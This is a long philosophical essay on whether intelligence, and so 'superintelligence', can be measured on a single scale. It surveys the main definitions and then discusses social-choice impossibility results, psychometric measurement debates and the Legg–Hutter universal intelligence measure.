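# Can intelligence be defined as a single scalar that increases?

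## What does "superintelligent" mean, and could it just mean "more intelligent"?

A superintelligence is a mind, usually an imagined machine, that is far more intelligent than any human. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have written about the idea since the 1960s. They disagree about whether such a mind is possible, what would follow if it were and, less prominently, what the word means.

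Much of this writing treats intelligence as a scalar, a quantity that a single number can express. Temperature is a scalar, so we can always say which of two rooms is warmer, or that they are equally warm. Intelligence may not work that way. Togelius (2023), a computer scientist, finds an implicit assumption in debates about AI that intelligence is a scalar with no upper limit. He objects that this conflicts with the common view that people have several somewhat independent mental abilities.

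One way around the dispute is to say that "superintelligent" just means "more intelligent than humans". On this view, the term needs no theory of intelligence, because anyone who has watched a child grow up already knows what "more intelligent" means. This comparative definition is appealing because it requires so little, but the better-known definitions require more.

### The main definitions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that would "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any human being, however clever. The word "all" matters because designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpasses people at all such activities therefore surpasses them at designing machines, and Good based his further argument on this conclusion.

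The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, described a mind that far outdoes human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". This is a domain definition, which compares the machine with humans field by field and requires it to do better in nearly all of them. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, develops the same idea by defining grades of performance. A machine is weakly superhuman in a domain if it beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. It is strongly superhuman if it beats everyone by a significant margin, and optimal if nothing could do better. A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. The definition includes optimal performance because in games like tic-tac-toe, a careful person can always force a draw, however intelligent the opponent.

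In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) used "AI+" for an artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Neither definition lists any domains. Chalmers acknowledges that both assume intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. For simplicity, he proceeds as if some measure gave every system an intelligence value, and later tries to do without this assumption.

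Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, borrowed the term AI+ but wanted it to depend less on "a notional scale of intelligence". His AI+ must have significantly greater cognitive sophistication than a human being, and it must not be achievable just by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026, since revised), sets the highest bar. It uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a machine at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that beats large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. As a rough scale, an ASI should at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and finish in perhaps a tenth of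 the time. Fixing the technology at 2010 keeps the human standard from rising as tools and textbooks improve. Otherwise, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and handing it the task.

| Definition | Better than whom? | By how much? | At what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (1965) | Any person, however clever | Far | All intellectual activities |
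| AI+ (2010) | The most intelligent human | Any amount | Intelligence, treated as one measure |
| AI++ (2010) | The most intelligent human | As far as that person is above a mouse | Intelligence, treated as one measure |
| Bostrom's superintelligence (2014) | Humans | Greatly | Virtually all domains of interest |
| ASI (2026) | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts with ten years | Reliably, and perhaps ten times faster | Virtually all tasks and domains |
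| Comparative definition | Humans | Any amount | Intelligence, with no further account |

Most of these definitions combine three ingredients: superiority (the machine is better), margin (it is better by a lot) and breadth (it is better across many domains). A machine can have some of these without the others. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, each have superiority and margin in one domain, and Genewein and colleagues exclude both for lack of breadth. They also suggest that a machine that only matched human experts, but did so across a broad set of tasks, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and ASI. That seems right, since no living person is an expert in everything.

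The comparative definition requires superiority to humans but no particular margin or breadth. It is closest to what Chalmers calls AI+, though he reserves the word "superintelligence" for AI++. Dropping the margin is mostly a matter of taste. A low bar is fine if it is stated, but the definition should specify which humans it means, since about half of us are already superintelligent if the standard is the median human. Dropping breadth is more serious. Two people who disagree about whether a machine qualifies can check the domains that a domain definition lists, but under the comparative definition they first have to settle what "intelligence" means.

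### The argument for "more intelligent"

Defenders of the comparative definition think that the word can carry this weight. Their argument runs like this:

1. Things of at least five kinds become more intelligent: people, firms, scientific fields, AI programs and biological species.
2. So "more intelligent" has a meaning that we already grasp, with or without a theory of intelligence.
3. Nothing shows that humans are the upper limit.
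4. So "superintelligent" can mean "more intelligent than humans".

This is a reconstruction. No single author appears to use all five kinds of example, and some of the authors this reconstruction draws on would reject it as a whole.

The blogger Scott Alexander comes closest to the comparative definition in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He compares people, species and AI programs: Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, chimpanzees are more intelligent than cows, and the language model GPT-4 is more intelligent than its predecessor GPT-2. He also gives the best defence of the second step, using an analogy with physical strength. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for a long list of claims about lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and grip. These claims tend to be true or false together, so one word can cover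 them all without anyone having to believe in an essence of strength. Alexander thinks "intelligence" works in the same way. But he still includes margin and breadth, because the machine he imagines is smarter than humans in many ways, though perhaps not all, and in enough of them that the gap between humans and chimpanzees feels like an apt comparison.

The example of firms comes from the economist Robin Hanson. In the podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania 2023), he counts firms as "superintelligences" that we already have. He uses them for nearly the opposite purpose from the argument's, to show that superintelligences can exist and improve only slowly. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, the AI safety educator Robert Miles accepts the example more reluctantly. He grants that SpaceX is superintelligent at rocket design, because it designs better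 rockets than any single engineer could. But a pocket calculator is superintelligent at arithmetic in the same sense, and Miles says that this is not enough.

The claim that scientific fields become more intelligent has the least support. Genewein and colleagues use a research field as a benchmark for what a large group of experts can do, and they remark that technology and education make people more capable. Shanahan points to several thousand years of progress, from agriculture to robots on Mars, with little sign of change in the brain's genetic blueprint. He calls this "merely" human progress and asks what might lie beyond it. Neither source concludes that a field became more intelligent. A defender of the argument therefore has to add the premise that a community able to solve more problems than before has become more intelligent, not just better equipped.

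The sharpest objection to the second step is that it is circular. The psychologist Steven Pinker raised it in an exchange hosted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, arguing that "smarter than humans in every way" leaves open what "smarter" means. Pinker defines intelligence as the use of information to attain a goal in an environment, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, concedes that he has no principled definition of superintelligence. He instead gives the example of a machine that would say whatever Albert Einstein would say, but think a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours. Aaronson thinks nearly anyone would call that machine superintelligent.

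This is a fair reply to the charge of circularity, since people learn many words from examples and use them well without a definition. But people who should agree on this example don't. Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence, and Shanahan builds the same exclusion into his test. By their standards, a faster Einstein is no more intelligent than the original. Pinker was not persuaded either, because Einstein had poor judgement about quantum physics and world government, and a machine that reached the same opinions in seconds would be no wiser. So our everyday grasp of "more intelligent" is good enough to compare Einstein with a toddler, but it does not settle whether speed counts, and speed is one of the most obvious ways in which a machine might surpass us.

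The claim that nothing shows humans to be the upper limit is better supported. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson gives reasons to think that we are nowhere near that limit. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and limited energy all restricted the size of the human brain, and our ancestors gained nothing from a talent for algebraic number theory. Chalmers thinks it is not very plausible that humans sit at a peak with no easy path upwards. In some fields, machines have already gone further than people had. Genewein and colleagues list AI results that include faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers on which much of computing depends.

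A definition does not strictly need this step, though. Aaronson distinguishes whether we could recognise a thing if we saw it from whether physics allows it to exist, two questions that Pinker had conflated. We could recognise a perpetual motion machine, and we know what the phrase means, even though physics presumably rules such machines out. Likewise, if humans did turn out to be the limit, "more intelligent than humans" would describe nothing but would still be meaningful. Talk of an upper limit also presupposes a single scale along which minds can be placed. Evidence that machines beat us at Go or at finding algorithms shows only that we are not the limit at those tasks.

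### Three things that "becomes more intelligent" can compare

"Becoming more intelligent" literally means changing over time. Some of the examples in the argument do not describe a change, and together the examples mix three different comparisons.

Sometimes we compare a thing's intelligence with what it was earlier. A girl of twelve can solve problems that defeated her at seven, and we can say so without ranking her against a firm or a chimpanzee. Scott Alexander gives larger-scale examples at Astral Codex Ten. Writing let people pass on what they had learned, and iodine supplements raised the IQ of whole populations by a few points. We still have to specify what improved. Alexander leaves open whether writing raised anyone's IQ or only made people smarter in practice. A blogger at Econlib, thinking mainly of standard IQ, doubts that smarter creatures have any tendency to increase their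 own intelligence. The two may disagree less about the facts than about whether learning counts as an increase in intelligence.

Comparing two members of the same kind, such as two pupils who sit the same exam, is often easy because they face similar tasks and have similar equipment. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a reply to Alexander's essay, attributes much of the correlation between human abilities to the roughly similar mental architecture that all humans have. But even comparisons between humans have limits. Alexander says that we can't necessarily answer whether Einstein was smarter than Beethoven.

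We also sometimes compare things of different kinds, such as a person with a chimpanzee, SpaceX with an engineer, or a language model with its user. The two things have no shared past to use as a baseline, and there may be no test that applies to both.

Several of the five kinds of example look different once we ask what they compare. GPT-2 and GPT-4 are separate programs, so "AI programs become more intelligent" describes either a product line that improves over time or differences between members of one kind. Saying that chimpanzees are more intelligent than cows compares two kinds of animal and doesn't imply that either has changed. SpaceX can outperform a lone engineer whether or not it is cleverer than it was ten years ago.

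Defining "superintelligent" as "more intelligent than humans" requires a comparison between different kinds of minds. Showing that a machine has improved on its earlier self is not enough. Einstein presumably got better at physics as he grew up, and Beethoven at composing, but we still cannot say which of them was more intelligent. Similarly, a machine might improve for years on every test its makers set, and it could remain unclear whether it had become more intelligent than humans or only very good at those tests.

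Different kinds of intelligence can sometimes still be compared. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from the If Anyone Builds It online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, answers no, but points out that humans are still clearly ahead of chimpanzees and that a machine could be ahead of humans in the same way. This is a reasonable reply, but humans and chimpanzees are easy to compare because the gap is wide and covers many abilities. The comparative definition doesn't specify how wide the gap must be or how many abilities it must cover. A machine that was slightly ahead of us at some things and behind at others would be much harder to judge.

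## What must be true for intelligence to be a single number?

If intelligence were a single number, we could judge a machine that was better than us at some things and worse at others simply by comparing its number with ours. This works because numbers have two properties. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and if a is larger than b and b is larger than c, then c cannot be larger than a.

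"At least as intelligent as" can match the numbers only if it shares both properties. It must be complete, which means that it ranks any two things or makes them tie. It must also be transitive: if a is at least as intelligent as b, and b as c, then a is at least as intelligent as c. For a finite collection of things, these conditions are enough. We line the things up from least to most intelligent, number them from the bottom and give ties the same number. (Infinite collections need a further technical condition.)

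Transitivity can fail if "more intelligent" means "better at most abilities". Suppose three systems, A, B and C, have levels (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three abilities. A beats B on the first and second abilities, B beats C on the first and third, and C beats A on the second and third. A is then more intelligent than B, B more intelligent than C, and C more intelligent than A. This is Condorcet's paradox, better known from majority voting. A few philosophers accept such cycles for "better than", but most think that no comparative allows them, as D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out in *Multidimensional Adjectives*. If most philosophers are right, "more intelligent" cannot mean "better at most abilities".

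### Improving on oneself and beating a rival

Completeness is the harder condition to meet. Suppose a system improves from (4, 5, 6) to (5, 6, 7) on three abilities, while a rival scores (9, 2, 6).

The improved version dominates the earlier one, since it is better at everything. We can therefore say that it has improved without knowing how much each ability matters. Any weighting will agree, provided that no ability has a negative weight and at least one has a positive weight. The rival is a different matter:

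| System | Levels | Total with equal weights | Average with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | (4, 5, 6) | 15 | 4.75 |
| Improved version | (5, 6, 7) | 18 | 5.75 |
| Rival | (9, 2, 6) | 17 | 6.5 |

With equal weights, the improved system wins by 18 to 17. If the first ability counts for half and the others for a quarter each, the rival wins by 6.5 to 5.75. When the other two abilities share the remaining weight equally, the rival wins once the first ability's weight passes 5/13, or about 38%. The scores don't determine whether that weight should be above or below 38%.

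Being unranked can't mean being equally intelligent. Without weights, the rival is also unranked against the earlier version, because it is better at the first ability, worse at the second and equal at the third. If "unranked" meant "equally intelligent", the rival would be equal to both versions, so the two versions would be equal to each other. They can't be, because one is better than the other at every ability.

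Examples of self-improvement therefore establish at most a partial order, and sometimes not even that, because many real improvements come with losses. A system that went from (4, 5, 6) to (6, 7, 5) would not dominate its earlier version, because its third score fell.

### Order, difference and ratio

Suppose, though, that we did have a complete ranking. How much we could then say would depend on the type of scale. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, describe three types by the changes we can make to the numbers without losing any real information:

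| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | What it lets us say | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | A is more intelligent than B | Finishing places in a race |
| Interval | A new unit and a new zero point | Also: A is ahead of B by more than C is ahead of D | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | A new unit only | Also: A is twice as intelligent as B | Mass or length |

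Temperature shows the difference between the last two. The ratio of two temperatures depends on where the scale puts its zero. 20°C is twice 10°C in number, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees. Equal differences stay equal when the scale changes. The steps from 10°C to 20°C and from 20°C to 30°C are both 18 degrees in Fahrenheit.

Definitions of superintelligence require different kinds of scale. "More intelligent than humans" requires only a ranking. Chalmers's definition of AI++ compares the gap between machine and human with the gap between human and mouse, so it requires at least an interval scale. "Ten times as intelligent as a human" requires a ratio scale. Definitions limited to one domain can sometimes avoid the problem by using units from that domain, such as games won or years of expert work.

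Measuring the rate of growth also requires more than an order. Suppose four successive generations of a system score 1, 2, 4 and 8, so that intelligence appears to double each time. The base-2 logarithms of these scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which show steady progress. Replacing each score x with x/(1+x) gives 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, which show progress slowing down, and scores on this scale can never reach 1. All three sequences put the generations in the same order, so on an ordinal scale none is more correct than the others.

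These transformations arise naturally. If 1, 2, 4 and 8 are the odds of solving a problem (1 to 1, 2 to 1 and so on), then 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9 are the probabilities, and the logarithms are the "log-odds" that statisticians routinely use. The same results from the same four systems show explosive, steady or slowing progress depending on which column we plot. This is a difficulty for any argument about the speed of an intelligence explosion, and Chalmers discusses it in his own argument.

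### Combining several abilities

The ordinary meaning of "intelligent" might already contain a rule for combining abilities. Linguists and philosophers have studied whether there are such rules for adjectives that depend on several dimensions, such as "healthy", "democratic" and "intelligent".

These adjectives differ in how many dimensions they require. One serious disease is enough to make a person sick, but a person has to be free of all of them to be healthy. In *The Double Nature of Negative Antonymy*, the linguist Galit Sassoon tested this contrast using the word "except", which goes naturally with claims about all of something. "Healthy except for high blood pressure" sounds fine, but "sick except for normal blood pressure" sounds odd. About 25 people rated each of several hundred such phrases for naturalness, and Sassoon used the ratings to score 36 adjectives. A positive score means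 that the adjective leans towards requiring every dimension, and a negative score means that it leans towards requiring only one. "Healthy" scored 2.57 and "sick" −1.83, while "intelligent" scored only 0.66 and "stupid" −0.93. So English speakers seem much less inclined to require every dimension for "intelligent" than for "healthy".

Another possibility is that we count dimensions. Sassoon and Fadlon, in *The role of dimensions in classification under predicates predicts their status*, cite earlier research in which counting is common among adjectives of this type. As D'Ambrosio and Hedden describe Sassoon's theory, a person is intelligent if they reach the required standard on enough dimensions, and at least as intelligent as someone else if they reach it on at least as many dimensions.

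D'Ambrosio and Hedden show that this account fails for "more intelligent", though it may be a fair account of when we call someone intelligent. If the standard is 4 for each ability in the example above, the earlier version, at (4, 5, 6), and the improved version, at (5, 6, 7), both meet all three standards. Counting the standards met makes them equally intelligent, although the improved version is better at all three abilities.

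D'Ambrosio and Hedden propose instead that a comparative depends on a rule for combining dimensions, and that ordinary usage often allows several such rules. A comparison is definitely true if it holds under all of them. On this account, the improved system is definitely more intelligent than its earlier self, but it is vague whether it is more intelligent than the rival, just as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suspect that completeness still holds, because one of the two systems is always at least as intelligent as the other, even when nothing determines which.

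#### Arrow's theorem

Could we do better by looking for the right rule? A famous result from the theory of voting limits the options. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked how to combine the preferences of many voters into one ranking of the candidates. D'Ambrosio and Hedden put dimensions in place of voters and the things we want to compare in place of candidates. We might want a rule to meet these conditions:

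- It works for every possible combination of levels.
- If one thing is better than another on every dimension, it is better overall.
- How two things compare overall depends only on their own levels, whatever else is in the ranking.
- No dimension is a "dictator" that settles every comparison on which it has a preference.
- The overall ranking is complete and transitive.
- The rule uses only the order of things on each dimension, with no information about the size of gaps and no comparison of one dimension with another.

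Arrow proved that no rule meets all six conditions when there are at least three things to rank and a finite number of dimensions (more than one).

The last condition is especially restrictive because it rules out adding up scores. Suppose we report the first ability in half-points, so that 5 becomes 10 and 9 becomes 18. The systems have not changed, but the rival now overtakes the improved system, 26 to 23. Equal weighting is therefore not neutral, because its effect depends on the size of a point.

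We have to give up at least one of the conditions. If we give up completeness, we can rank one thing above another only when it dominates, which leaves many pairs unranked. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find so many gaps implausible as an account of what speakers mean. If we give up transitivity, we can let the majority of dimensions decide, but we have to accept that the ranking may contain cycles.

We could also stop requiring the rule to handle every combination of levels. D'Ambrosio and Hedden note that a person with superb verbal ability and terrible spatial reasoning would be unusual, and the general factor in human test scores reflects the correlation between people's abilities. But similar impossibility results hold under weaker versions of this condition. It is also a poor condition to weaken if we want to compare people with machines, since AlphaGo is superb at Go and can do nothing else.

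D'Ambrosio and Hedden think the most natural escape is to use richer scales. If each ability has an interval scale, and we can say how many points on one are worth a point on another, we can use weighted sums again. If each ability has a ratio scale with no negative values, we can multiply the scores instead, and we don't need to compare points across abilities. Changing the unit of one ability then multiplies everyone's total by the same amount, which doesn't change the order. Each ability can still have a weight, which is the power we raise its score to. The economists Kai-Yuen Tsui and John Weymark proved that, given a few reasonable conditions, a product of this kind is the only rule that works for such scales.

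In the running example, multiplying the scores gives the improved system 5 × 6 × 7 = 210 and the rival 9 × 2 × 6 = 108. If we count the first ability twice, the improved system still wins, by 1,050 to 972, although addition with the same relative weights favoured the rival. If we count it three times, the rival wins by 8,748 to 5,250. Richer scales therefore make an overall ranking possible, but they don't determine which ranking to use.

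#### Abilities on different types of scale

The abilities that make up intelligence also probably do not all have the same type of scale. Reaction time has a ratio scale, but we may only be able to put essays in order of quality. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya about such mixtures. She assumes that the dimensions fall into two or more groups, each with its own type of scale, and that we cannot compare dimensions in different groups. Under conditions much like Arrow's, plus the requirement that tiny changes in level not cause jumps in the ranking, the overall ranking can depend on only one group. If reaction time and essay quality were the two groups, we would have to rank minds by just one of them.

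Hedden and Nebel think that many rules for combining mixed dimensions become available if we work with quantities such as "5 kilograms" instead of bare numbers. Suppose that the numbers for the length, width and height of some boxes all double. Either the boxes have grown or someone has switched from inches to half-inches, and Khmelnitskaya's mathematical framework does not distinguish these cases. Requiring a ranking to stay the same is reasonable when only the units change, but much less reasonable when the things themselves have changed. Working with quantities lets us impose this requirement for changes of units without also imposing it for changes in the things themselves.

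This diagnosis seems right to me, but it may give defenders of a single scale less than they want. Hedden and Nebel do not argue for any particular rule, and they doubt that one method suits every concept. No theorem rules out an overall ranking of minds, but someone still has to choose the rule and explain why others should accept it.

### Is intelligence a quantity at all?

In the examples so far, abilities have had numerical values. The psychologist Joel Michell argues that psychologists have never justified assigning such numbers. A test score is a number, often a count of correct answers, but that doesn't show that the ability behind the score is a quantity.

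Michell (2000) argues in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* that a quantity must have an additive structure, as length does, since one length can be the sum of two others. Some attributes, such as grammar and kinship, lack this structure. Whether an ability has it is an empirical question, so measurement involves two tasks. The scientific task is to find out whether the attribute is a quantity, and the instrumental task is to devise a way to measure it. Michell says that psychometrics, the science of mental testing, took up the second task without doing the first. He partly blames the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who in 1946 defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule. Under that definition, almost any scoring system counts as measurement. Michell calls psychometrics "pathological" because, in his view, it accepts the untested hypothesis that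 abilities are quantities and hides the fact that nobody has tested it.

Being able to rank people does not answer this objection. *Thorndike's Credo*, a later article on the assumptions behind mental testing, uses Michell's term "the psychometrician's fallacy" for inferring that an attribute is quantitative because it is ordered. For example, the scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 0, 1, 2, 3 put four people in the same order, but the gaps between scores grow in the first set and are equal in the second.

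#### How one could test it

There is a way to test for quantity that starts from nothing but order. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published the theory of additive conjoint measurement, which applies when two factors jointly produce a result. Suppose that how well a person does on a question depends on the person's ability plus the easiness of the question. Now take three people, Ana, Ben and Cara, and three questions, and suppose we observe that:

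1. Ben does at least as well on question 1 as Ana does on question 2.
2. Cara does at least as well on question 2 as Ben does on question 3.

If ability and easiness add, then Cara must do at least as well on question 1 as Ana does on question 3. This follows because when we write both observations as sums and add them together, Ben's ability and the easiness of question 2 appear on both sides and cancel, which is why the condition is called "double cancellation". We can test the prediction just by seeing who did better on which question, without measuring anyone's ability, and if Cara does worse, the additive theory is wrong.

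Michell thinks psychologists should have been running tests like this all along. Shalizi, a statistician who discusses Michell's work in the *Bactra Review*, agrees in the case of Charles Spearman's theory of general intelligence. That theory treats a test score as the sum of a general ability and an ability specific to the subject, so conjoint measurement applies to it directly.

#### The reply from item response models

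Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, partly accept Michell's criticism. They agree that it applies to classical test theory and to the common habit of adding up answers and calling the total a measurement. Classical test theory defines a person's "true score" as the average they would get over infinitely many independent repetitions of the test. Nobody can carry out those repetitions, so the definition fits any test and no result could contradict it.

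But they deny that it applies to item response models, which predict the chance that a given person will answer a given question correctly. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Someone whose ability matches the difficulty has a 50% chance, and someone one unit above it has a 73% chance. Because ability and difficulty combine by subtraction, the Rasch model is a version of conjoint measurement that allows for luck and careless mistakes. The original theory doesn't allow for them, which Borsboom and Mellenbergh consider unreasonably strict. Researchers also test item response models against data and regularly reject them.

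They concede that these tests never isolate the hypothesis that ability is a quantity. A model may fit badly because ability is not a quantity, because the questions draw on more than one ability, or because the curve has the wrong shape. They consider this normal in science, where hypotheses are always tested in groups.

They also argue that double cancellation is not a fair test on its own. One question might be harder than another for highly intelligent people but easier for everyone else, perhaps because the cleverest people look for a complicated answer and miss the simple one. Ability and difficulty would then not combine by addition, even if intelligence were a quantity.

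Michell replied in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004) that he had accused psychometricians, not their models, and that his critics had misunderstood the philosophy of science they appealed to. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science* (2008), he still held that users of item response models had not seriously tested whether the attributes are quantities.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh convince me that this is not a pathology, but their reply doesn't supply the missing evidence. Even a Rasch model that fits well does not determine which numbers to use for ability. We can rewrite the model so that the odds of a correct answer equal ability divided by difficulty, and it will make the same predictions. Four generations of a system might have abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the original version (using base-2 logarithms) and 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the rewritten one. We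 cannot tell from the data whether ability rose steadily or doubled each time.

The comparative definition can survive this, since it needs only an order. It has trouble with questions that are harder for some minds than for others. Borsboom and Mellenbergh's example involved a few odd questions and a few very clever people, but a machine might find a large share of our hard questions easy and a large share of our easy ones hard. A model that fitted human test-takers well could then stop fitting once the machine was included, and we would have no common scale for comparing it with people.

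## Has anyone defined one number for every possible system?

A common scale for people and machines might have to be based on something other than human test questions. In the most thorough attempt to make intelligence a scalar, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula that gives any system a single number, based on every task that a computer could set.

### Universal intelligence

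*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent can be anything that receives information and acts on it, such as a person, a fly or a chess program. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. Rewards replace instructions because we can't tell a rat or an unfamiliar machine what its goal is, but we can reward it for the right behaviour.

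The formula for an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ(π), or "upsilon of π", is the agent's universal intelligence.
- Σ means that we add up the terms for every environment μ that a computer could simulate, including those with an element of chance, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
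- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. A 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8 and a 10-bit environment a weight of 1/1,024.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight partly because there are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Their other reason is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its fifth number is 58. IQ tests treat 10 as the right answer, and Legg and Hutter want an agent to do well on average if it expects simple patterns.

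The weights add up to at most 1 and each total reward is between 0 and 1, so every agent's score is a definite scalar between 0 and 1. This means any two agents can be compared, and the ranking is transitive. Unlike an IQ, which compares a person with a population, the score doesn't depend on how any other agent performs. The formula also seems to determine how much each ability matters, because program length sets the weights.

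Surprisingly, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. The simple learner makes some progress in a huge number of environments, while Deep Blue excels in only one, which counts little towards the score. Legg and Hutter can't say where humans would rank. Much of the human brain specialises in information from our senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. So nobody knows what score a machine would need to surpass humans on this scale.

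Nobody can compute the score exactly, either. To find K, we would have to rule out every shorter program, but we can't always tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program. We can keep finding shorter programs and approach K from above, but in general we can't know when we have reached it. Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable" in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

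Legg and Hutter think a definition can be sound even if we can only approximate it. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although no finite set of tests can check for every regularity. A practical test of intelligence could use a sample of environments and replace Kolmogorov complexity (K) with a measure that also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already did something similar with letter sequences. The sequence "a, d, g, j", which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", which continues with g, has a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter report that people's results on this test were intuitively reasonable.

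### The choice of reference machine

K has no definite value until we choose a language for the programs. Chess can be described in a few bits in a language with a built-in command for it, but takes a long program in a language without one. We choose the language by picking a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter call the one we pick the reference machine.

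Suppose agents X and Y perform equally well in every environment except two. X earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while Y earns 0.4 and 0.8. The shortest programs for these two environments are 1 and 3 bits long on one reference machine, and 3 and 1 bits long on another.

| Agent | Contribution to score if K is 1 and 3 | Contribution to score if K is 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9/2 + 0.2/8 = 0.475 | 0.9/8 + 0.2/2 = 0.2125 |
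| Y | 0.4/2 + 0.8/8 = 0.3 | 0.4/8 + 0.8/2 = 0.45 |

X is more intelligent according to the first machine and Y according to the second, though neither agent has changed.

One universal machine can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to K. If we use these weights to predict a computable sequence, switching machines adds only a fixed number of mistakes, however long the sequence is. But rankings of agents are more sensitive to the choice of machine, and a difference of 2 bits was enough to reverse X and Y.

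Hutter later helped show how serious the problem is. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied a version of the measure that discounts future rewards. They proved that for any behaviour a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives that behaviour a score as close as we like to the maximum. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

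Which agents score near the top also depends on the reference machine. AIXI is a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to have the highest possible score, though no computer could run it. Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left. We can define an environment where going left first means no reward ever, while any other first action brings full reward forever. Leike and Hutter show that some reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and an agent that goes right first scores at least 0.999.

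Defenders can reply that such machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings can depend on the machine, but they expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to answer this by looking at how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but the stable probabilities his method required do not exist. We could insist on a short translator to some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard machine. Even this might not exclude much, because Leike and Hutter's estimates of the translator's length for a rigged machine depend partly on the complexity of the behaviour it favours, and doing nothing is very simple.

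Another option is to agree on a reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), a paper on prediction, proposes a "Schelling point" machine, one that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Agreement would remove the ambiguity, but unlike a switch from metres to feet, which never changes which of two rods is longer, a new reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent.

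#### Self-improvement across all environments

Dominance does not depend on weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that we still can't use it to compare an agent with its earlier self if we include every computable environment. If one agent earns more than another in some environment, there is a first situation in which they act differently and the first agent earns more as a result. Another environment leads to the same situation, then gives full reward for the second agent's action and nothing for any alternative. Neither agent can therefore dominate the other.

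One of Legg and Hutter's own examples shows how this could happen to someone who learns. A stranger points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" You get the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. An intelligent player has learned to say yes by the thirteenth note. But the stranger shoots anyone who says yes to that one, so a player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. To say that learning made the first player more intelligent, we have to treat such games as rare or leave them out. Even comparing someone with their earlier self requires some restriction on which environments count, although people can agree on "the problems a twelve-year-old meets at school" much more easily than on a reference machine.

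### No free lunch

Counting every environment equally to avoid choosing weights doesn't help, as the "no free lunch" theorems show. David Wolpert and William Macready made these theorems famous in the 1990s, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) summarises them as the result that all learning algorithms perform equally well when we average over all possible data.

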